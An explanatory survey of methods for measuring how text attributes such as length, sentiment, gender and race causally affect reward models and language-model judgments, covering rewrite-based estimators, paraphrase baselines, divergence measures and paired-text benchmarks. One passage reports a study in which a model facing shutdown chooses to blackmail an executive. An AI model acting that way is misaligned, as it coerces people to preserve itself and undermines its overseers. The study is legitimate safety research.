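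Asking another language model to check the rewrites is risky too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four LLM judges on passages in which an edit had altered the meaning, for example by turning "often" into "always". The judges wrongly approved the same edit 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. A checklist helped a great deal. With it, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80.

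### Tests with nearly known answers

The full typo experiment used many film reviews and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the double-rewrite method can cancel the effect of spelling corrections. The test favours the method, though, because GPT-4o is unlikely to correct more typos when it removes an opening vowel than when it adds one.

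In the second test, the "reward model" was DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its scores. Reber and colleagues selected 9,374 film reviews so that length became increasingly associated with sentiment. At first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. By the end, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

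The naive estimate of the effect of length rose sharply as the association grew stronger. Both rewrite estimates stayed close to zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The drift could arise if rewriting makes a review's sentiment clearer. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score, and lengthening a short negative one would lower its score, so length would seem to reduce the score in both cases.

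A third test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. The researchers expected helpfulness to affect ArmoRM's scores but did not know by how much. As they strengthened the association between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate grew, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double rewrite more stable. This shows that the added correlation has little effect on RATE's estimate, but not that the estimate is the right size, because a method that always missed half the effect would be just as stable.

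### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE and the naive method to several reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the rewards to compare models with different scales. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment.

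The NCSOFT reward model was designed to correct several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for longer responses. RATE suggests that NCSOFT reduced this preference less than the naive estimates imply, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

Some of the gap between the two methods may come from the rewrites rather than from confounding, particularly for helpfulness. The paper prints eight randomly chosen HelpSteer responses with ArmoRM's scores, and seven of the responses are labeled "helpful". For those seven, the single-rewrite effect averages 0.038 and the double-rewrite effect averages almost exactly zero. The first rewrite reduces one of them, an answer about treatments for anxiety, to "There are pills and talking." The second turns that into a request for the user to give more details about pills. Seven responses are too few for a reliable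 estimate, but they suggest that RATE may understate the effect of helpfulness when the first rewrite destroys information.

The larger effect of sentiment might also have two explanations. Other properties of positive and negative texts could partly hide the effect in the original data, as in the earlier example where accuracy hid the effect of length. Alternatively, the rewrites may be more extreme than the originals. One film review praises the acting but calls the story a jumble, and after two rewrites it calls the story "a rich tapestry". Comparing glowing and damning versions would give a larger effect than comparing ordinary reviews.

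### Padding and added content

Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their results suggest that, for the models they tested, much of the apparent preference for long answers comes from other properties of those answers. But they told GPT-4o only to make each answer longer or shorter, which it could do in more than one way.

One of their examples explains why shaking our limbs after stretching feels good. The original has about 70 words, the longer rewrite about 115 and the final shortened version about 55. All three say nearly the same thing, so the extra words are padding. ArmoRM scores them 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, respectively. Length adds 0.013 to the score by the single-rewrite estimate but subtracts 0.011 by the double-rewrite estimate.

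In another example, the first rewrite adds explanations to a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The second rewrite should have shortened the list again, but it keeps some of the explanation. The two rewrites, which RATE compares, may therefore differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite. This would reduce the estimated effect of length even if the reward model gave a fixed bonus for every extra word.

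Across the eight randomly chosen answers the paper prints for this test, the single-rewrite effect of length averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite effect averages 0.002. Several of the original answers have missing capitals or careless punctuation, which GPT-4o fixed while lengthening them. Much of the apparent benefit of length in these examples may therefore come from better presentation.

Added information is a mediator if we ask what happens when a model writes longer answers, and a confounder if we ask whether extra words alone raise the reward. A reward model with a small RATE estimate for length may still give much higher scores to answers that are longer because they explain more. The estimate also provides little evidence about unusual kinds of length. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly propose and refine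 possible biases, and found that the leading open model Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing. An instruction to make an answer longer would probably never produce redundant spacing.

More specific rewriting instructions help. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to study wordiness, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and their choices often differed from those of human raters. This is consistent with the small average effect measured with RATE, because a model can prefer the longer version in most pairs by only a tiny margin.

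Even here, the edits added content as well as length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains a recommended daily duration and a reference to cortisol, so the longer version has more detail and more technical vocabulary. If the rewriter adds these when lengthening a text and removes them when shortening it, the double rewrite includes their effects in its estimate of the effect of length.

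### Correlation and rewriting in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two methods in newer models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school maths questions. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. A language model then rewrote the correct answers to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewriting. The researchers also measured the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts and answers.

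| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the wordy correct answer | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

For DeBERTa, the oldest model, both methods indicate a preference for longer answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of normal length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was made much longer. For the other four models, the two methods give opposite results. Longer responses on the benchmark tend to get higher rewards, but making a correct answer wordier makes these models less likely to choose it. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected.

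They also tried to correct the models by removing the direction in each model's internal activity that separates wordy from concise answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose the wordy correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. But the correlation between length and its reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who monitored only the correlation would think this successful correction had made the length bias worse.

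The perturbation also has weaknesses. It uses a single rewrite, so the wordy answers may differ from the originals in ways other than length. The prompt asked for more explanation and context, and the rewriting model might have introduced mistakes while adding them. Shortening the wordy answers again and scoring the results, as RATE does, would help show how much of the drop came from length. The two measurements also used different kinds of question, and a model may score wordy answers lower in maths but not elsewhere.

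Part of the positive correlation comes from pooling answers to different prompts. If some prompts call for longer answers and their answers also tend to receive higher rewards, length and reward will correlate even if length doesn't affect the reward for any individual answer. Fein and colleagues checked this with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The mean absolute correlation across the five models was 0.32 for all answers pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation within prompts was slightly negative, at −0.06.

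Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences between prompts, but the longer answer may still be the better one. Regressions on pairs of texts have the same problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) regressed the choices of five reward models on the difference in length between two candidates. On pairs of short scenarios from an ethics test, each extra token was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.14 in the log-odds of choosing a scenario. For ten extra tokens, that corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance to between 67% and 80%. The regression does not control for what the extra words describe, so the rise may not be caused by length.

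The result also depends on how researchers measure length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, so redundant spaces and repeated phrases count the same as new facts. It treats the number of paragraphs as a separate bias, but longer answers usually have more paragraphs, so each bias may confound estimates of the other.

### Correcting for length

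Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, emphasise that a regression weight on length depends on both the reward model and the set of responses. A correction that removes the association between length and reward in one set may leave or reverse it in another. They examined an existing method that fits a curve to this relationship and subtracts it. On the AlpacaEval answers, the method reduced the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, all four newer models had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. The same-prompt result matters because developers often use a reward model to choose among several answers to one prompt.

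To correct a reward model for length, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to find a direction for length inside the model. The network learns from natural differences in word count, and lengthening and shortening rewrites establish which way the direction points. A separate component absorbs other changes the rewrites share, such as a more polished style, so that the network does not treat them as length. RATE's second rewrite serves a similar purpose.

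Liu and colleagues choose which attributes to correct on a new dataset partly by how strongly each attribute varies with the reward, which brings back the risk of confounding. Their method still raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on a difficult benchmark designed to expose such biases. The improvement shows that the corrections helped on that benchmark, but it does not measure how much of the original reward was due to length.

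Penalising length can also change other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As they increased the penalty from zero to its highest level, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favour the more confident answers that result.

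## Separating an attribute's effect from sensitivity to wording

RATE rewrites whole responses, so unintended changes are hard to avoid. Replacing a single word changes less of the text, but language models also respond to rewording that preserves meaning, so a change in output after a one-word edit may not be due to the attribute.

In *Compared to What?* (May 2026), Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace demonstrate this with 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, selected so that the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender ("she" for "he", "female" for "male") changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 14.9% of the questions. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed the answers on 14.1%. Chance could easily produce that 0.8-point difference (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not good evidence of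 gender bias by itself.

A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often, on 7.4% of questions after gender swaps and 6.0% after rewording. The 1.4-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the larger model seems to respond slightly more to gender than to ordinary rewording. But reporting the full 7.4% as the effect of gender would probably overstate that effect several times.

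### Edits as bundled treatments

There are many ways to change a patient's gender in a prompt, such as replacing "he" with "she" or adding "female" after the patient's age, and each also changes the vocabulary or grammar. An estimate from one version measures the effect of gender in general only if all the versions have the same effect. Epidemiologists call this assumption *treatment variation irrelevance*, which *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes as an exposure affecting a person in the same way however the person came to be exposed. Yang and colleagues argue that text edits violate this assumption because each edit combines a change in the attribute with a particular change of wording.

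*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, one signal raised the outcome for Black users relative to White users while another lowered it, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

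Wording can affect a model's advice even when the model does not infer the attribute that the wording is meant to suggest. For example, rewriting a request in African American English suggests the user's race but also changes the grammar. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the model OLMo 2 to guess the user's race, it never inferred from dialect that the user was Black, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the advice of either of the other two models.

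Researchers can respond to bundling by making a narrower claim, for example about replacing "he" with "she" rather than about gender. They can also test many versions and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead average the effect over whatever versions the edits produce, and compare that average with the effect of edits that leave the attribute alone.

### Matching paraphrases to edits

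Their main comparison is the *paraphrase baseline*, which is the change in output caused by rewording that keeps the meaning and edits about as many tokens as the perturbation does. They divide the number of tokens that the targeted edit inserts, deletes or replaces by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that share. If every attempt misses, they normally keep the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the target. In one patient's question, for example, the gender swap changed 1 token out of 58, so the paraphrase changed one too, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

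Matching the amount of rewording matters because heavier rewording changes more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of its answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. Comparing an attribute edit with a much heavier or lighter paraphrase would therefore understate or overstate the attribute's effect.

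The test is paired. If $T_i$ is the size of the change in output after the targeted edit to text $i$, and $B_i$ is the size of the change after the matched paraphrase, the test asks whether

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(T_i - B_i)$$

is larger than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some questions are close calls, where almost any edit changes the answer, and these contribute to both $T_i$ and $B_i$.

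The test shows only whether the model is more sensitive to the attribute than to ordinary edits of the same size. It doesn't separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, because changing "he" to "she" may disturb a model more or less than changing "somewhat" to "fairly" for reasons unrelated to gender, and no paraphrase can isolate that part of the effect.

If changing a pronoun changes a patient's diagnosis, that may still be a problem for the patient even if changing an adverb could also have changed it. Comparing the two effects matters for choosing a remedy, because training a model to ignore gender will do little if its answers change after any rewording.

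### Measuring how much an output changes

The simplest measure of change is the *flip rate*, the share of inputs for which the model gives a different answer after the edit. Like a score at temperature 0, it misses any shift in probability that leaves the same answer on top. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) uses the probabilities themselves. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

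$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two sets of possible answers do not overlap. A third measure, the change in log-odds, also shows the direction of the shift.

Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its probability of "yes" is above 0.5. The table compares two edits that each lower this probability by 0.10.

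| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| From 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

Only the second edit counts toward the flip rate, although the first has the larger effect by both of the other measures. The first edit triples the probability of "no", from 5% to 15%, without crossing the decision boundary.

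Sampling the answers instead of taking the most probable one does not solve the problem. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that if a model gives one sampled yes-or-no answer to each version of a text, then

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + \delta^2,$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the rates at which the model disagrees with itself when asked about the same version twice, and $\delta$ is the change in the probability of "yes". For the shift from 0.95 to 0.85, the rates of self-disagreement are 9.5% and 25.5%, which average 17.5%. The edit brings the expected flip rate to 18.5%, so a shift of ten percentage points adds only one point to it. A flip rate no higher than the model's self-disagreement is therefore poor evidence that an attribute has no effect.

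Yang and colleagues compared the measures in simulations that added effects of known size to Llama's real log-odds. JSD detected moderate effects well, whereas the flip rate's detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate. However, JSD requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

### Reanalysing medical decisions

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains patient descriptions from two sources, including a Reddit forum for health questions, along with versions edited by Llama-3-8B. For one type of edit, the model was prompted to swap the patient's gender while "making no other changes". The original study concluded that changes to gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts.

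Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with paraphrase baselines. They edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered three questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether to use resources such as lab tests. Five measures of change for each combination of edit, model and question made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colourful language and the 8B model. Neither gender edit changed the answers significantly more than paraphrasing did.

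The style results depended heavily on the baseline. Colourful language changed the 8B model's answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than matched paraphrases did, and 26 points more often than adding a single irrelevant sentence at the start ("A family member came with me to the appointment"). The irrelevant sentence was a weaker baseline because it added far fewer tokens than the colourful edits changed.

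Even the matched paraphrases often changed too little of the text to match the heavier edits. Among the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, 153 had paraphrases that fell short of the target. One colourful rewrite required 222 token changes to a 58-token text. This mismatch makes an effect of style easier to find, so the five significant results are less secure than they look. It hardly affects the gender results, because 98% of their paraphrases were within the tolerance.

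A weaker baseline samples the model again with the prompt unchanged. Against this baseline, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect, but 12 of those 14 did not beat the paraphrase baseline. Some of that drop may come from differences between the tests, because the resampling test used ten answers per prompt and the paraphrase tests mostly used other statistics. Still, an audit that controlled only for sampling randomness would have reported many more effects.

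As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped each patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped for 87% of patients with the 8B model and 96% with the 70B model, far above the paraphrase baselines. As a negative control, they raised each patient's age by one year and asked the same question. For the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046). The gender swap shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but it is little evidence that the method would detect a small one.

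### Signed and unsigned changes

Flip rate and JSD measure how much an output changes, regardless of direction, so they can hide a bias that consistently pushes outputs one way. Suppose that any rewording moves the log-odds of "yes" up by 1 in half of the texts and down by 1 in the other half, and that changing the patient to a woman has the same random effect plus a consistent effect of −0.5.

| | Half of the texts | Other half | Average size | Signed average |
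|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change to a woman | +0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The average size is 1 in both cases, so comparing unsigned averages shows no difference, however many texts are included. The signed average reveals the bias because the random effects of wording cancel. With 100 randomly chosen texts, the noise in each signed average has a standard deviation of about 0.1, much less than the bias.

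Yang and colleagues used a signed measure on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and had two Qwen3 models identify the profession. They then fitted

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, and $d_i$ is 1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average of these differences after reversing the sign for swaps to male. If swapping makes the text slightly awkward and this has the same effect in both directions, it cancels out, much as shared errors do in RATE's double rewriting.

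The estimated shift in log-odds was −0.49 for the 32B model and −0.52 for the 8B model, both highly statistically significant. A shift of that size would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so most biographies were far from the decision boundary, and for the 32B model gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias is real but would rarely change the classification in this task. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's flip rate was no longer significantly above the baseline, while the signed estimate was still clearly different from zero.

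The distinction also matters for DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 scenarios that each ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person. Yang and colleagues compared the profile of a white 60-year-old man with 14 others that differed in gender, race or age. None of the 14 contrasts changed the outputs of either Llama model significantly more than matched paraphrases did. However, their five measures do not show whether the answer moved towards "yes" or "no".

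The shifts were large before comparison with the baseline. In the 70B model, changing the man's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Changing his race to any of the other three groups raised the log-odds by 0.69 to 0.89. The shifts for race were also positive in the 8B model. The contrasts are not independent findings because they share a reference profile, but rewording effects that were random in direction would tend to cancel over 70 scenarios.

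Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here because it suits edits in two opposite directions. They could still have subtracted the average signed shift after paraphrasing from the average after each demographic change. Without such a test, the result of 0 out of 14 does not rule out a consistent preference.

A signed average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. If changing a patient from a man to a woman makes a model more cautious about chest pain and less cautious about back pain, the two effects may cancel in the average. Only an unsigned measure or separate averages for each condition would reveal them.

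A signed comparison still needs a baseline, because changes in wording can also shift ratings consistently in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to responses that four LLM judges were checking for bias. In all 25 noise conditions, the changes produced false findings of bias more often than they hid real bias.

The choice of baseline affected Yang and colleagues' analysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 patient cases for testing bias in pain treatment. They tested whether GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was less likely to recommend treating Black or Asian men than White men. Positive estimates in the table mean it was more likely to recommend treating Black or Asian men.

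| Comparison | Against matched paraphrases | Against an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black versus White | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| Asian versus White | −0.004 | −0.087 |

Only the −0.087 counted as significant. Switching baselines moved both estimates by the same 0.083, presumably because the paraphrases and the extra sentence changed the model's willingness to treat. Every edit here changed a White patient to another group, so a directional effect of the baseline does not cancel out as it does on Bias in Bios. The tests were also one-sided, covering only worse treatment of the non-White patient, so the +0.117 counts as a null result (p = 0.999) even though it would have been significant in a test in the other direction.

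### What a null result can rule out

An edit may have an effect even if it doesn't change significantly more answers than a paraphrase does. One reason is that the sample may be too small to detect the difference. The MedPerturb reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, so it could miss fairly large differences. For example, colourful language changed the 8B model's answers about visiting a clinic more often than paraphrasing did, by 6 percentage points, but this difference in flip rate was not statistically significant.

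Another reason is that paraphrases can change the meaning. A doctor might consider a "fairly intense" ache slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a good model's ratings might reflect that difference. A reasonable response to the change in meaning would then count as sensitivity to wording, and the targeted edit would need a larger effect to stand out from the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the edits from paraphrases, which need not mean that the attribute had no effect.

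To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the data exclude anything larger. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this for pain ratings. They tested 24 configurations of 17 newer models on Q-Pain and six other cases, comparing patients of different races and sexes on the same case with the same random seed. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioids, they detected no difference but say this does not prove there is none, because their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in treatment decisions.

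Positive controls are more informative when they include effects of several sizes. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rank job, loan and emergency-care cases that differed in the person's name. To check their method, they planted artificial disparities in the emergency-care rankings. The method detected a disparity of 0.50, estimating it as 0.48. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not reliably distinguish that disparity from zero.

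They also wanted to rule out a penalty of 0.067 rank positions, the size an earlier study had reported for one minority group. For hiring, they used extra data to rule out any penalty for Black applicants above 0.052 positions. For lending and emergency care, the upper limits were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible.

### When unnatural edits understate an effect

Sensitivity to wording can make an attribute look more important than it is, but a clumsy edit can make it look less important. The evidence for the second effect comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2025), which edited a model's own reasoning rather than its inputs. The study used scenarios in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. It inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the model's written reasoning and measured how often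 the model still chose blackmail.

Handwritten sentences had almost no effect. The researchers also had the model continue its own reasoning many times and kept continuations that expressed the intended doubt or concern. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to handwritten sentences often clashing with the surrounding reasoning, which led the model to ignore them or soon return to its earlier reasoning. The resampled sentences may also have contained other details that affected the decision.

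A model does not write the essays or speeches it rates, so this result may not carry over to edited inputs. But if an editor inserts a polite sentence into a hostile email and the rating barely changes, the model may be giving the sentence little weight because it does not fit the rest of the email. A consistently polite email might still receive a much higher rating.

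## Benchmarks with paired texts and known concept changes

A method that uses only unaltered texts has to predict how an edit would have changed the rating. Benchmarks of paired texts can test these predictions. The texts in each pair differ in one known attribute, which these benchmarks call a *concept*. Researchers can run a model on both texts, measure the change in its output, and compare it with each method's estimate. Two benchmarks do this for language models, and the method that performs best on one is among the worst on the other.

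### Restaurant reviews edited by people

The lobster review introduced earlier comes from CEBaB, the benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable to make the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive or negative, or to remove it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the four attributes in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited attribute had its intended value.

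The models under study predict the star rating. The *individual causal concept effect* of an edit is the change in a model's output for one review,

$$\text{effect} = f(x') - f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the edited version and $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the five ratings. Averaging over many reviews gives the average causal effect, which *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) had defined for attributes of images.

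The pairs already show what drives a model's ratings on average. The table compares BERT, a small language model trained to predict star ratings, with the crowdworkers.

| Change from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's rating (stars) | Effect on people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT ranks the attributes as people do, but it responds more strongly to service and ambiance.

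### Measuring the error of an estimate

A method's error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and the norm difference compares only their magnitudes.

In the benchmark's illustration, people give the lobster review four stars, but two stars when it is edited to describe the lobster as terrible. If a model predicts both ratings with certainty, the effect of the edit is (0, 1, 0, −1, 0), because all the probability moves from four stars to two.

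| Estimate | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fall from four stars to three | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall from four stars to one | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No effect | 1.41 | undefined | 1.41 |

None of the distances accounts for the order of the star ratings. Under L2 distance, an estimate that is one star off scores as badly as an estimate of no effect.

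### The competing estimators

Three of the methods need only the model's outputs and attribute labels:

- CONEXP is the naive difference, so every review gets the same estimate for a given change.
- S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from all four labels. It then changes the label for the edited attribute and takes the difference between the two predictions, so it adjusts for the other three attributes.
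- Matching looks for a real review with the labels that the edited review would have. For the lobster review, that means one with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise. The estimate is the model's output for that review minus its output for the original.

The other methods use the model's internal activity. TCAV finds a direction in this activity that is associated with an attribute and measures how the output responds to a small step in that direction. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide credit among such directions. INLP removes the directions that reveal an attribute and compares the outputs before and after. CausaLM retrains the model to remove information about the attribute from its internal activity while keeping information about a likely confounder.

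These are the errors for BERT. Lower is better.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP (naive difference) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner (regression) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

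Only S-Learner clearly beat matching on any measure, with a lower L2 error. INLP was slightly ahead on L2 and cosine distance, but by no more than the variation between training runs. Abraham and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the information each method receives. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM do not receive the direction of the change, so if a review does not mention noise, they give the same estimate whether the edit adds pleasant music or unpleasant noise. The benchmark also uses some methods in ways they were not designed for. TCAV, for instance, originally counted how many inputs in a dataset an attribute pushes towards a given class.

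Regression had lower errors than the naive difference on all three measures, for BERT and the three other models that predicted five ratings. We would expect this if adjusting for the other attributes removes some confounding. However, S-Learner's estimate can also vary from one review to another, which is a second advantage.

Matching is a weaker standard than its rank suggests. For another of the models, an LSTM (an older type of network), matching had an L2 error of 0.86, which is worse than the score for always predicting no effect. That score is roughly 0.76, because CausaLM had an L2 error and a norm difference of 0.76 and a cosine distance of 1, which together imply that its estimates were practically zero. The ranking also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict only whether a review was positive or negative, matching had a lower L2 error than S-Learner (0.19 versus 0.31), whereas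 S-Learner had the lower error with five ratings.

The human edits are imperfect. In one pair, the ambiance is supposed to change from negative to unmentioned, but the texts are "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" People gave the first text one star and the second five. The edit changed the reviewer's overall opinion, but the benchmark counts the difference in ratings as an effect of ambiance.

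In 176 cases, two edits had the same original and the same goal. People's ratings differed by at most one star in most of these pairs. One star is a small gap for an edit to the food, but it is larger than the average effect of noise.

### Methods that learn from edits or write them

Later methods did much better on CEBaB by using the text of edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) trained a copy of each model on pairs of reviews. The copy receives the original review and a marker for the intended change, and learns to predict the first model's output for the edited review. For BERT, this reduced the L2 error from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45. Giving S-Learner the same edited reviews only reduced its error to 0.73. S-Learner uses only four labels per review, so it can't measure how much a particular diner disliked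 the food, even with more reviews.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote the edits. Averaged over the three distances and five models, these edits had an error of 0.30 to 0.32, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.58 for matching on labels. Averaging over ten matched reviews instead of one reduced the matching error to 0.49. Even averaging over ten random reviews with the desired value of the edited attribute gave a lower error (0.54) than using a single matched review. Much of the matching error therefore comes from the peculiarities of the individual review chosen.

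Gat and colleagues also propose a simpler test called *order-faithfulness*, which a method passes if it ranks changes in the order of their true effects. They prove that any method based only on unaltered data can fail this test, because a hidden confounder could reverse the true order without changing the data. They also prove that methods based on edited texts pass the test if the edits produce the right output on average. The Shorebreak edit shows that edits don't always meet this condition.

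They repeated the comparison on tweets. The task was to identify the writer's stance, and the edits changed the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower error (0.39) than the best matching method (0.59). But GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, so ChatGPT may have scored well because it edits like GPT-4. The same concern applies to CEBaB if language models edit short reviews much as crowdworkers do.

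### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced human edits with texts generated from a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations that determine each attribute from its causes and a random noise term. In their data on job applicants, for example,

$$\text{education} = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \varepsilon\big),$$

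limited to values from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Race runs from 0 to 3 in the order Black, Hispanic, White and Asian, age has three levels from 0 to 2, and gender is 0 for women and 1 for men. Other equations determine work experience, certificates and the candidate's quality. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the attribute values, an invented persona and a template based on a real statement.

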